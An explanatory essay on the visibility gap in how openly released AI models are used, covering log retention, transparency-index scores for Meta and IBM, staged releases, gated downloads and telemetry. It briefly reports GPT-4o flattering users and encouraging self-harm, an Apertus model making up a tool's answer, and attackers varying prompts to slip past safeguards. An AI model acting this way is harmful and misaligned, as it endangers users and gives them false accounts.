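# What developers can and cannot know about how openly released AI models are used

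## What a developer stops seeing when it releases a model's weights

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what output the model produces from a given input. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Most people never handle the weights of the models they use. They have hosted access, which means the model runs on someone else's servers and they send it requests through an app or an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. ChatGPT and Claude work this way.

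An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, such as Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. People usually download the weights from a model hub, a website that hosts models. Hugging Face is the best known, and many Chinese developers also use ModelScope. Users can run the model as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, and they can publish the altered version. Some licences permit nearly any use, while others rule out commercial use or list forbidden purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source.

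A model's downstream use is everything that other people do with it after its release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, treats knowledge of this use as necessary for measuring AI's effect on society and finding where it causes harm. The developer of an open-weight model can observe only some of this use, and the part it cannot observe is called the visibility gap.

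### One request on two routes

Suppose an accountant in Lisbon uses a developer's own hosted service to ask a model about a change in tax law. She has an account, so the developer has a name or at least an email address. If she pays, it also has billing details, which usually include a country. Her IP address, the number that identifies her internet connection, is a separate clue to where she is. The server records the time of her request, and the developer has the text of her question and the answer, at least for a while. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days. These can contain prompts, responses and the output of automatic classifiers. The company also holds account, billing and usage data. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same 30-day period for API traffic, with some exceptions.

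A developer can learn a good deal from records like these. Anthropic drew a random sample of a million Claude.ai conversations from one week of August 2025, assigned them to countries by IP address, left out those that came through VPNs (services that disguise a user's location), and sorted them by task. Brazilian users asked unusually often for translation and legal help. Using timestamps, Anthropic (2026) found that recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic would still have to guess the accountant's profession, because it classifies the task and cannot conclusively identify the job of the person who asks.

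Stored text also lets a developer compare requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Someone who looks at the requests one at a time can easily miss this pattern.

Now suppose the accountant's firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on an office computer. The hub may log the download, but after that her questions and the model's answers travel only between her keyboard and the office machine. She needs no account with the developer and pays it nothing, and the developer receives no text, IP address or timestamp. The weights are only numbers and don't transmit data. If the program that runs them collects statistics, those go to whoever makes the program. The model would work just as well if the firm disconnected the machine from the internet.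 Some users download a model for this reason. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions healthcare and finance as fields where people need to use a model without sharing sensitive data.

### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, and list five properties that set open models apart:

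- Broader access. The weights are widely available, and limits on who may have them are hard to enforce. Meta offered its LLaMA 1 model only to approved applicants in early 2023, and by March copies were circulating publicly.
- Greater customizability. Users can fine-tune a model, compress it or cut parts out of it, so the model in use may differ a good deal from the one that the developer tested.
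- Local adaptation and inference. "Inference" is the technical word for running a trained model. Users can do this, and make their changes, on their own hardware.
- Inability to rescind access. A developer can ask a hub to stop offering the file, but it cannot revoke the copies that people already have, and those people can pass them on.
- Inability to monitor or moderate use. The developer does not observe inference by default, and so cannot easily step in when someone misuses the model.

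Whether a developer can monitor the use of a model after releasing its weights depends on where people run it. They may use their own computers, machines rented from a general cloud provider such as Microsoft Azure, or a company that specialises in serving models, such as Together or Amazon's Bedrock service. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a specialised host knows which models its customers use, so a developer might arrange some monitoring with it. A general cloud provider may not know what runs on the machines it rents out, and when people use their own computers, there is no host to make an arrangement with. The lack of monitoring is therefore a default that the developer can change when a specialised host serves the model, but probably not in the other two cases.

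The lack of records also puts open developers at a commercial disadvantage. Kapoor and colleagues observe that they generally don't have the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve their models. A developer that publishes weights therefore has a reason to want this information apart from any duty to report it.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the loss of control with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. According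 to Bengio and colleagues, hubs can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. Developers of open-weight models also cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, so a developer may not know which version of its model people are running, let alone what they are using it for.

Kapoor and colleagues write of an inability to monitor, and Casper and colleagues say that central monitoring is generally impossible. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious, saying that monitoring is harder than for closed models and that there are fundamental limits to how thorough it can be. Their wording is probably better, since specialised hosts exist and keep records. The three publications share contributors, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Casper all belonged to the writing group of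 the *International AI Safety Report*, and Bengio is one of Casper's co-authors. But their agreement isn't needed to show that a developer receives nothing from a model on someone else's computer, since that follows from how the software works. How large the visibility gap is for a particular model remains an empirical question.

### What hosted developers do not see either

Developers of hosted models know less about downstream use than the accountant's first request suggests.

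Developers do not store the text of some customers' requests. OpenAI lets approved API customers keep their content out of its abuse logs. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses once the API has responded, according to its *API and data retention*. Anthropic narrowed this option on June 9, 2026, when it began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models, saying it could not otherwise detect misuse that shows only across many requests. The change is fairly good evidence that the company had been unable to review some of its past traffic.

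Other requests never pass through the developer's servers. When a company supplies a model to Amazon Bedrock, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) copies the software into accounts that the supplier cannot enter. AWS's *Data protection* states that suppliers therefore have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and completions. This holds even for Claude Fable 5 and its successors, for which Anthropic requires human review. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and does the review itself, and Anthropic does not receive the content. Anthropic therefore sees about as much of individual requests to Claude on Bedrock as Meta would see of requests to Llama there. But Anthropic has more bargaining power, because it could make review a condition of access to its model. A developer cannot do that once anyone can download the weights and take them to another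 host.

Some API customers are businesses that build products on the model. If the accountant uses tax software that sends her question on to OpenAI, OpenAI's customer is the software company. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that such companies attach a scrambled identifier for each of their users. OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests on to models from many providers, gives the provider a single identity for a customer's whole account if the customer does not label its users. Anthropic found that 77% of the API transcripts in its August 2025 sample showed automated use, mostly with a whole task handed over, and it describes the output as flowing directly to end users or into other systems. Anthropic can classify the text of such a request, but it cannot tell from its logs what the customer's product then does with the answer.

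Developers see even less of the people whom the output affects. If the accountant relies on a wrong answer, her client pays the penalty, and the client appears in nobody's logs. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that it had lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside user sessions. It started a survey that April and linked about 9,700 responses to usage data. But the respondents were all fairly frequent Claude users, so the survey covers people in the accountant's position but not their clients.

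Developers disclose little about the downstream impact of their models. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, cited in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, scores developers on what they make public. They averaged 15% on downstream impact, the lowest score of any area. A low score may mean that a developer doesn't know its models' impact or that it knows but doesn't publish the information, and the index doesn't distinguish between the two. Lack of knowledge may explain part of the result, since, according to Bengio and colleagues, use across many sectors makes it hard even for developers to track all of a model's applications.

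So a developer knows far more about requests to a hosted model than to an open-weight one (who sent them, when, from where and in what words), but the difference is much smaller for purposes and consequences. With either kind of model, someone who wants to know whether it has changed how accountants work would need to ask accountants.

### What open-weight developers still see

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still run its own service. DeepSeek offers a chat app and a paid API alongside its downloadable models, and OpenAI, which published gpt-oss, runs one of the largest hosted services in the world. When people use an open-weight developer's own app or API, the developer can collect all the same kinds of data that the accountant's first request produced.

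It is hard to generalise from these records. People often download a model because they handle confidential data or want to alter it, so the users of the developer's own app probably include fewer hospitals and banks than a representative sample would, and hardly anyone with a modified copy. The developer also cannot tell from the records what fraction of all use they cover, which we can call the observed share. Suppose that a developer's own service handles 10 million requests a day. The observed share is 83% if people send another 2 million to copies elsewhere and 10% if they send another 90 million, but the developer's logs would look the same either way.

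Outside companies that distribute or run open models can supply some of the usage data that developers lack. Those that offer downloads can count them, and those that run models for customers can count requests or users. Both could publish regular figures. The California report recommends paying attention to these distribution channels because open-model developers may be poorly placed to track impact themselves.

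Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the decisive break at the point where the public can download the weights, because a developer can watch usage, revoke access or shut the model down before then but not afterwards. This is right about control, but developers lose sight of usage more gradually, and some of that loss comes before any download, as the table's entry for outside hosts shows. A gated download, also in the table, requires people to give details or accept terms first.

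| Release route | What the developer sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Its own app or API | Account, billing details, time, approximate country, and usually the text for a limited period | Text under zero-retention agreements; the people behind a business customer; what happens to the output |
| An outside host | Nothing about individual requests by default; perhaps totals, if the host agrees to share them | Customers, traffic and text, of which the host may keep records |
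| Gated download | The details that each person gave, and when | Whether the details are true; all use after the download; copies passed on to others |
| Free download | The download count, where the hub provides one | Who downloaded the file, and all use after that |
| Re-upload by others | Nothing, unless someone finds the copy; then any count that the site publishes | Who took the copy and what they do with it; peer-to-peer sharing may leave no count anywhere |

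## Deciding what a report on downstream use should answer

Anyone reporting on a model's downstream use has to choose the questions before looking for data. The most developed set of questions comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2024 scores the California report cites. Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), MIT and Princeton published editions in 2023, 2024 and 2025. "Foundation model" is their term for a large model that other people adapt or build products on. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call indicators, and a developer gets one point for each question on which it has published enough information. The total measures disclosure, not whether the model does good or harm.

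### The questions of 2023 and 2024

The 2023 and 2024 editions had the same 100 questions. Seven were about impact, and five of those are close to what most readers would want to know about downstream use. The table gives their wording from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), with each main question separated from the words that set its scope.

| Indicator | Main question | Scope | What earned the point |
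|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream applications | "is the number of applications dependent on the foundation model disclosed?" | "Across all forms of downstream use" | A meaningful estimate, with some account of what it means to depend on the model |
| Affected market sectors | "is the fraction of applications corresponding to each market sector disclosed?" | "Across all downstream applications" | A meaningful summary, even a vague or incomplete one |
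| Affected individuals | "is the number of individuals affected by the foundation model disclosed?" | "Across all forms of downstream use" | A meaningful estimate, with a clear definition of "affected" |
| Usage reports | "Is a usage report [...] disclosed?" | "that gives usage statistics describing the impact of the model on users" | A meaningful summary of usage statistics, even a vague or incomplete one |
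| Geographic statistics | "are statistics of model usage across geographies disclosed?" | "Across all forms of downstream use" | Country-level figures, even vague or incomplete ones |

The other two impact questions were whether the developer describes how it monitors use in each distribution channel and whether it offers users any redress for harm.

Some of these questions are narrower than they look. The researchers define affected individuals mainly as potential users of applications, so the accountant in Lisbon would count but not her client. Anyone who wants a report to cover affected third parties has to add a question about them.

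The question on market sectors is about each sector's share of applications, which can differ a lot from its share of use. Suppose 99 hobbyists and one national health insurer each build an application on a model. Health care then accounts for 1% of applications, even if the insurer sends most of the requests. Reporting both shares would be better where data on both are available.

The phrase "all forms of downstream use" is too broad, because it covers every copy of a model on every office computer. No open-weight developer can fully report that. The researchers seem to have allowed for this by accepting estimates for some questions and incomplete answers for others.

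Even so, hardly any developers answered. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored 14 developers, including six with open-weight models, such as Stability AI with its video model Stable Video Diffusion. No developer earned the point for market sectors, affected individuals, usage reports or geography, which helps explain the 15% average for downstream impact. Of the Index's 23 topics, only access to training data scored lower, at 7%.

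The 15% score probably makes the developers look better than they are. Fourteen developers and seven questions make 98 possible points, and 15% of that is about 15. All of those points must have come from the questions on monitoring, redress and the number of applications, since no developer scored on the other four. A developer could earn the monitoring or redress point by stating that it had no such mechanism. The scorers also said they were lenient, usually rounding up when an answer deserved half a point.

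### What the 2025 edition kept, dropped and added

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the list. It has 55 new questions, 36 adapted from old ones and nine left unchanged. Two groups replace the old impact group, one with five questions on usage data and the other with seven on impact.

Only one of the five questions in the table, the one on geography, is unchanged in the 2025 list. The list no longer includes questions on the total number of applications, the share in each market sector or the number of affected individuals. It also omits the general usage report and the old questions on monitoring and redress.

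The new questions are more specific. For usage data, the researchers ask for the five largest distribution channels that give the developer usage data, the number of queries a month in each, a dataset that sorts queries into categories, and a policy on keeping and deleting data. For impact, they ask for the five largest outside products that use the model, the number of users of the developer's own products, the split between consumers and businesses, the five largest business users, the five largest government contracts, and any quantitative assessment of benefits. They kept an older question about which of the developer's own products are built on the model.

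Wan and colleagues revised their questions partly because companies had disclosed nothing on some topics, and they now often ask only for the top five items. Some older questions also required information that another company held, so for several questions a developer can now earn the point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the party it depends on.

The 2025 questions are easier to answer from ordinary business records, but they are further from what the public needs to know. A developer could earn all 12 points without anyone learning how many hospitals use its model. A report on an open-weight model should therefore keep the 2023 questions as its aims and treat answers to the 2025 questions as evidence towards them. In practice it would ask:

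- through which channels people get or use the model, and how much use passes through each
- which products and organisations depend on it
- in which sectors and countries people use it
- how many people use it, and who else its output affects
- what benefits and harms have followed

### How open-weight developers scored in 2025

The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged 41 points. The five with open-weight flagship models (IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged higher than the eight closed developers in all three domains of the Index, which cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself and its downstream use. Averaging the published totals gives 50 for the open developers and 35 for the closed ones.

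That gap depends on two companies, IBM and AI21 Labs. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives IBM 95, the highest total in any edition, and AI21 Labs 66. The other three open developers, whose models are probably better known, came eighth, ninth and tenth: DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31, down from 60 a year earlier, and Alibaba 26. The median open developer scored 32 and the median closed developer 37, so the scores don't show that a typical open developer discloses more.

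Open developers also lose their lead on the questions about usage data, where they averaged 20% and closed developers about 28%. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba together earned one of the 36 points available to them for usage data and impact. Across all 13 companies, the averages were 25% for usage data and 29% for impact. These figures can't show whether disclosure has improved since 2024, when the figure was 15%, because both the questions and the companies have changed.

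The zeros for DeepSeek and Alibaba mostly reflect what outsiders could find. According to Stanford CRFM (2025), seven companies, including Meta and IBM, submitted their own reports. The Index team prepared the other six, including those on DeepSeek and Alibaba, from public documents and then sent each company its draft scores. Meta's and IBM's reports are therefore a better guide to what an open-weight developer can say.

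### Meta's answers on Llama 4

Thirteen questions in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* relate to downstream use. Item 62 is about the model's main distribution channels, and items 65 to 76 are the questions on usage data and impact. Meta earned one point out of 13.

It did not answer nine of them: the main channels, the number of queries, the types of query, data retention, geography, outside products, the split between consumers and businesses, the largest business users, and government contracts. For each one, the scorers explained that the developer had not disclosed the information.

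When asked which channels supply it with usage data (item 65), Meta answered "Meta's Family of Apps", its name for Facebook, Instagram and its other apps. The scorers gave no point because "The specific distribution channels with usage data are not named." Meta gave the same answer when asked which of its own products use the model (item 70) and received no point for the same reason. When asked for the number of users (item 72), Meta wrote, "Meta AI has 1 billion monthly active users across Meta's Family of Apps." The scorers wanted figures for each application.

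The only figure for the scale of use in these answers is the billion users of Meta AI, the company's own assistant. It doesn't measure how many people downloaded Llama 4 or used it through another company. Since Meta counts its assistant's users, it could probably have broken the total down by app.

Meta earned its one point on the question about benefits (item 76). Meta linked to a page of customer stories, and the scorers picked one in which the company behind CodeGPT, a coding tool, reported that Llama 4 Maverick saved developers more than 30% of their time. Any quantitative assessment earns this point. The story is reasonable evidence that one company uses the model and likes it. But a customer that saved no time would be unlikely to appear on such a page, so these stories can't show how much customers typically benefit.

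Meta could have earned at least one more point with a single sentence. Item 71 covers outside products, and a developer gets the point if it says that it has no access to data on them. Meta may have left this out because it has some data from companies that host Llama, or because it didn't put much work into the report. Wan and colleagues found that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company makes.

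### IBM's answers on Granite 3.3

IBM earned 11 points on the same 13 questions, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. In its answers, IBM names watsonx.ai, its own hosted platform for businesses; Replicate, an outside host; and Ollama and LM Studio, programs for downloading models and running them on one's own computer. It also refers to tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.

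| Item | IBM's answer | Meta's score | IBM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62. Main distribution channels | By tokens: watsonx.ai, Replicate. By downloads: Hugging Face, Ollama, LM Studio | 0 | 1 |
| 65. Channels with usage data | None | 0 | 1 |
| 66. Amount of usage | No data | 0 | 1 |
| 67. Types of query | No data | 0 | 1 |
| 68. Data retention and deletion | A summary of company policy | 0 | 1 |
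| 69. Geography | Most watsonx.ai usage is in the US; no country figures for open channels | 0 | 0 |
| 70. Own products | Seven, all named | 0 | 1 |
| 71. Outside products | No data on use | 0 | 1 |
| 72. Users of own products | No data, partly because many customers run the software on their own premises | 0 | 1 |
| 73. Consumers or businesses | Only businesses on IBM's own channels; probably both elsewhere, but no figures | 0 | 1 |
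| 74. Largest business users | No usage data | 0 | 0 |
| 75. Largest government contracts | Governments need no contract to use open weights; IBM cannot name customers without their consent | 0 | 1 |
| 76. Benefits | Figures from two customers | 1 | 1 |

IBM earned six of its 11 points (items 65, 66, 67, 71, 72 and 75) by explaining why it could not supply the information. On the amount of usage, for instance, the scorers wrote that "Disclosure about no usage data suffices". IBM therefore scored 80% on usage data without publishing any count of requests. Someone who saw only the percentage might well assume that IBM knows a lot about how people use Granite.

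The explanations are still useful because they can show which gaps a developer could narrow. IBM said that its own terms bar it from seeing customers' usage data on watsonx.ai, even though it owns and operates the service. IBM could narrow that gap by offering customers different terms, but this would not let it see how people use copies of Granite on their own computers.

IBM's information about usage came from ordinary business sources. It knew which of its own products contain the model and that people had downloaded Granite millions of times from open channels. It also knew who its clients were, though not how much they used the model, and it collected case studies from some of them. The US Open tennis tournament produced 220% more match reports with Granite's help, and a company called Blue Pearl cut its data processing and analysis time by 65%. These examples have the same weakness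 as Meta's, since IBM's marketing staff sought them out.

IBM ranked watsonx.ai and Replicate by tokens consumed and placed most watsonx.ai usage in the US, but it also said it had no external usage data for any channel. It may have used billing records or the locations of its data centres. IBM didn't state its method, so a reader can't tell whether these answers are based on counts or impressions.

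### Three explanations for a zero

A zero can mean that the developer knows the answer and does not publish it. Wan and colleagues report that, for 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and that it withheld it to protect its competitive advantage. Meta probably also knows how many users it has in each app, but does not publish the numbers.

In other cases the developer does not have the answer but could find it out, so a claim not to know should be checked. For example, the rules for item 74 give credit to a developer that says it has no access to business usage data, and IBM said it had no access. The scorers still withheld the point because "there are other means for identifying the top-5 enterprise users", such as the revenue from each customer. That seems right, since IBM had said three questions earlier that it knew who its clients were.

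Finally, the developer may have no way to know, as with requests to copies of Llama 4 running on other people's computers. Bommasani and colleagues found this problem across the industry. Developers told them that they lack some of the information because only deployers (the companies that put a model into a product) or end users collect it.

A score of zero does not show why a developer left out usage statistics. Stanford CRFM's *IBM*, the 2024 report on an older Granite model, lists usage reports and geography as "Not disclosed" and scores both zero. Under a different heading, IBM said it would never have access to customers' data on watsonx, so lack of access was probably one reason the statistics were missing. In 2025 IBM gave this reason under the usage questions themselves and received points for it.

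A developer may also score zero because it did not fully understand the question, which Bommasani and colleagues suspected in many instances. Anyone who judges a developer by its zeros should ask which explanation applies to each one, because the remedies differ. Public pressure may help when a company is withholding a figure, but not when no one has it.

### Why the geography question is harder on open developers

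Developers don't get credit on item 69, which covers geography, for admitting that they have no data. The rule requires country-level figures, though these may be vague or incomplete. It probably omits credit for admitting a gap because its wording dates from 2023, before the researchers introduced such credit.

In its answer, IBM said that it had no country-level figures for Hugging Face, Ollama and similar channels. It listed the regions where watsonx.ai was available and said that most usage of watsonx.ai was in the US. It also said that it lacked detailed data for the many customers who run its software on their own premises. The scorers gave IBM no point, and their stated reason was "No disclosure of non on-prem usage". They seem to have meant that IBM should have published country figures for watsonx.ai. If so, IBM lost the point for omitting data that it could have found, and it got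 no credit for explaining why its other data was missing.

An open-weight developer with its own hosted service, such as DeepSeek, could earn this point by publishing country figures for that service alone, even if it accounts for only a small share of all use. A developer that only publishes weights has no such records. It could explain this fully and still score zero, unless a host or hub shared figures with it or it found a way to estimate use by country. A zero on geography is therefore weak evidence that an open developer is hiding something. Earning the point is also weak evidence that a developer knows where people use its model.

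The Index could fix this by asking about each channel separately. A developer would give country figures for every channel where someone keeps records, and for each of the others it would say who, if anyone, might have those figures. A report on downstream use can adopt this format even if the Index does not.

### Four grades of claim

Readers also need to know how the developer arrived at each statement. Four grades cover most cases: observed, estimated, expected from the licence, and unknown. To see how they work, imagine an open-weight model called Heron. Its developer runs an API and has published the weights under a non-commercial licence, which permits research and personal use but forbids business use without a separate agreement. The developer could write:

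- Observed: "Our API handled 40 million requests to Heron in May 2026, according to our server logs, which do not cover other hosts or downloaded copies."
- Estimated: "We estimate that other hosts handled 60 to 120 million requests in May, assuming that the five that sent us no figures resemble the three that did."
- Expected from the licence: "Because the licence forbids business use without a separate agreement, we expect most users to be researchers and hobbyists, but we have not checked."
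- Unknown: "We do not know how many people run Heron on their own computers, because those computers send us no records."

An observed claim needs to state the record it comes from and the channel and period it covers. Meta's figure of a billion users is an observed claim about Meta AI, and it would be false if quoted as the number of people who use Llama 4. An estimate needs to give a range and its most important assumption, so that a reader who doubts the assumption can recalculate.

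Claims based on a licence are the easiest to mistake for facts about use. A licence sets out what people may do with a model, but some of them will ignore it or never read it. Expectations based on a model's design need the same caution. When the 2024 scorers asked IBM which market sectors its model affected, IBM cited its work optimising Granite for finance. The scorers rightly gave no point, because optimising a model for finance doesn't show that financial firms use it.

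A developer that reports an answer as "unknown" should always give the reason. If it has a figure but prefers to keep it private, it should write "We have this figure and do not publish it" instead of "unknown." If it could find the answer but hasn't tried, it should say so, and ideally say what the work would involve.

Each statement is graded separately, so one question can have answers of several grades. On geography, Heron's developer might report observed country shares for its API, estimate them for the hosts that cooperate, and mark downloaded copies as unknown. If it adds the observed requests to the estimated ones, the total of 100 to 160 million is an estimate, and it excludes requests to copies that people run themselves.

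## Arranging sources of information before release

A developer often has to write "unknown" because nobody arranged a source of information before release. Until then, the developer holds the only copies of the weights, so it can decide who gets them first, what information people must provide to download them, and what hosting companies must report back. After release, it has little to bargain with. By planning ahead, Heron's developer could replace some of its unknowns with estimates, but no arrangement reliably provides information about a copy that one person re-uploads and another runs offline.

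### Releasing the model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives access to a few people first, then to more, and publishes the weights last. The Chinese developer Z.ai did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Paying customers also had access before the weights and licence were released, through an API and subscriptions from $18 a month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

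Z.ai delayed the weights for safety, but a developer can also use a hosted stage to learn how its model is used. As long as nobody else has the weights, every request goes through servers that the developer or its partners control, so they can observe close to 100% of use. The developer can record the countries, languages and tasks as a baseline. If its traffic drops after it publishes the weights, some customers have probably moved to copies run elsewhere, although others may have left for a competitor.

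The baseline leaves out users who were waiting for the weights, such as hospitals that are not allowed to send patient records to an outside company. It also includes many early customers who are only trying the model out.

Z.ai ran another kind of trial with a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash. People used it on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed that the model was its own and published the weights. A trial like this reaches people who would never have opened an account with the developer, but the developer still needs the platforms to pass on what they know about these users.

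The team behind Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, had a more modest early stage. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, describe how 15 organisations tested the weights of Apertus 1.5 a month before release. Around 50 engineers and experts took part, and they found faults that the team had missed, including a case where the model called an outside tool and then made up the tool's answer. Organisations that tested the model may not adopt it, but the Apertus team can ask all 15 in six months' time whether and how they are using it.

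The restrictions of a staged release no longer apply to anyone once it ends. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 after publishing the weights. The model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tunes.

### Asking people to register

A gated download gives the developer some information about each person who gets the weights from the official page. Meta's form for Llama 3.1 on Hugging Face had fields for name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title. It also recorded a location based on the person's IP address. People had to accept Meta's licence and its handling of their data.

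A developer with these records can publish a table of registrants by country, and perhaps a rough one by type of employer. Meta could probably have published a country table for Llama when it left the Index's question on geography unanswered. Where people registered is some evidence of where they use the model. But a consultant in Madrid may download it for a client in Lima, and people can enter a false country. Comparing the stated country with the IP location would catch some false answers, though not those from people who use a VPN.

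Apertus 1.5 has a gate with a different purpose. Xu and colleagues write that it records agreement to the project's acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developers forbid, and lets the developers send deployers updates. The record shows only that somebody accepted the policy, not that they read or followed it.

The list of contacts is probably more useful to someone writing a report, because the developer can survey registrants about whether they still run the model, what they use it for, and how many people rely on its output. The registration form should mention that a survey is possible, since people who gave an address to hear about updates may not expect one.

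Suppose Heron has 20,000 registrants, 2,000 of them answer the developer's questions, and 100 of those say they work in hospitals. The developer can report those 100. It could also multiply by ten to estimate that 1,000 registrants work in hospitals, but that assumes hospital staff are as likely to answer as other registrants, and it leaves out everyone who never registered.

Re-uploads are the main way around a gate. Many licences allow redistribution, so people often don't need a leak like that of LLaMA 1. Apertus 1.5's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone who has passed the gate republish the files without a gate. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, has published copies of Llama models that people can download without filling in Meta's form.

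People who use an ungated copy may want a compressed version that fits on their computer, or a file that a script can fetch without logging in. Most probably aren't hiding anything. A longer form makes an ungated copy more attractive, so a developer that asks for too much may learn less. Asking for country, type of organisation and intended use would provide most of the information needed for a usage report. Asking for a date of birth would probably add little.

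### Agreeing terms with hosting companies

Hosts have better records than hubs because they handle the requests themselves, but the developer benefits only if hosts share some of that information. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), repeats the Index researchers' point that developers depend on deployers for this information.

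A contract can turn this into a routine. A developer that wants to answer the questions in the 2023 Index might ask each host for:

- monthly requests and tokens for each version of the model, with fine-tunes counted separately
- the number of customers by country and, where the host knows it, by sector
- prompt notice of any serious incident
- permission to publish the totals, leaving out any group with fewer than, say, ten customers

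A developer can also learn something about use from payment terms. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that, according to a court filing, Meta receives a share of the revenue from companies that host Llama. Revenue is an imprecise measure of use because hosts charge different prices and give discounts, but the payments give a developer at least some idea of which hosts carry the most traffic.

The developer's bargaining power depends on the licence. If hosts need permission to sell access to the model, the developer can make reporting a condition. If the licence lets anyone serve the model commercially, a host can download it on the first day without signing anything, so the developer has to offer something in exchange for reports. It could offer early access, which lets a host have the model working at launch, or publicity. Xu and colleagues measured the speed of Apertus at five hosting companies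 and found that the slowest took more than twice as long as the fastest to produce replies of the same length. They published the results without naming the companies. A developer that did name hosts, or recommended some of them on its model page, could reasonably ask those hosts for monthly usage figures.

Even a willing host may not be free to share its data. Rao and colleagues cite work by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, which found that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing. Sharing only totals largely avoids the first problem but may not avoid the second, because a host can promise its customers that the developer will see no usage data at all, as IBM's terms for watsonx.ai show. The host would then also have to change its customer terms, which is much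 easier before it has customers.

These contracts miss hosts that never signed, companies that rent general-purpose machines, and people who use their own computers. They can also miss re-uploads on a host that did sign. If a customer brings a fine-tune of Heron called "ClinicHelper", the host may not know that it should count those requests as Heron's.

### Building usage reports into the software

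The programs that run a model can transmit data about its use, though the weights themselves can't. The open-source program vLLM, for example, sends usage statistics to its makers by default. According to its documentation, these cover the hardware, cloud provider, vLLM version and model architecture, and users can switch the reporting off. Because Llama and a fine-tune of Llama have the same architecture, the statistics can show that a family of designs is popular but not which model people run.

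A developer that wanted more information about use would have to persuade the makers of programs that run its model to report the model's name, or offer its own program and hope people prefer it. Anyone can avoid the reporting by using different software, disconnecting the machine from the internet or, if the program is open source, deleting the reporting code. Re-uploads make this easier, because whoever republishes a model can recommend any program.

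The more serious objection is that many people run a model locally so that nobody can watch how they use it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list privacy and offline use among the benefits of open weights in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote with Z.ai. Software that reports to the developer would take away part of that benefit, even if it never sent the user's prompts. Rao and colleagues describe a similar worry about AI agents, where timestamps and details of activity could help an outsider identify a user even though the agent's identifier reveals nothing by itself. For example, a competitor who saw how many requests a small law firm made each hour could learn when the firm was busy.

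The usual reply is that a developer needs only totals and can publish them without individual records. Rao and colleagues mention monitoring tools that already give the public only aggregated information about how people use a system. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats privacy as a minor concern for most of the disclosures it discusses, but makes an exception for detailed usage data.

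A promise to publish only totals answers only part of the objection, because someone still has to collect the individual reports. Users have to trust that person not to keep the reports, lose them or hand them over to a court.

A statistical method called randomised response lets developers estimate how a program is used while learning little about any single copy. Suppose each copy can detect whether it is running in a hospital. Before reporting, it simulates a coin toss. If the result is heads, it sends the true answer. If the result is tails, it tosses again and sends "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A single "yes" proves very little, because about a quarter of all reports are "yes" by chance, but the total is still informative. If *p* is the true share of copies in hospitals and *q* is the share of reports that are "yes", then *q* = *p*/2 + 1/4, and so *p* = 2*q* − 1/2. If 30% of 10,000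 reports are "yes", about 10% of the copies are in hospitals, with a margin of error of roughly two percentage points.

This protects the answer but not the fact that a report was sent, so the recipient still learns that a machine at some IP address is running the program. It also doesn't help with machines that have no connection. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how to monitor a system in such an environment, which is impossible with remote reporting.

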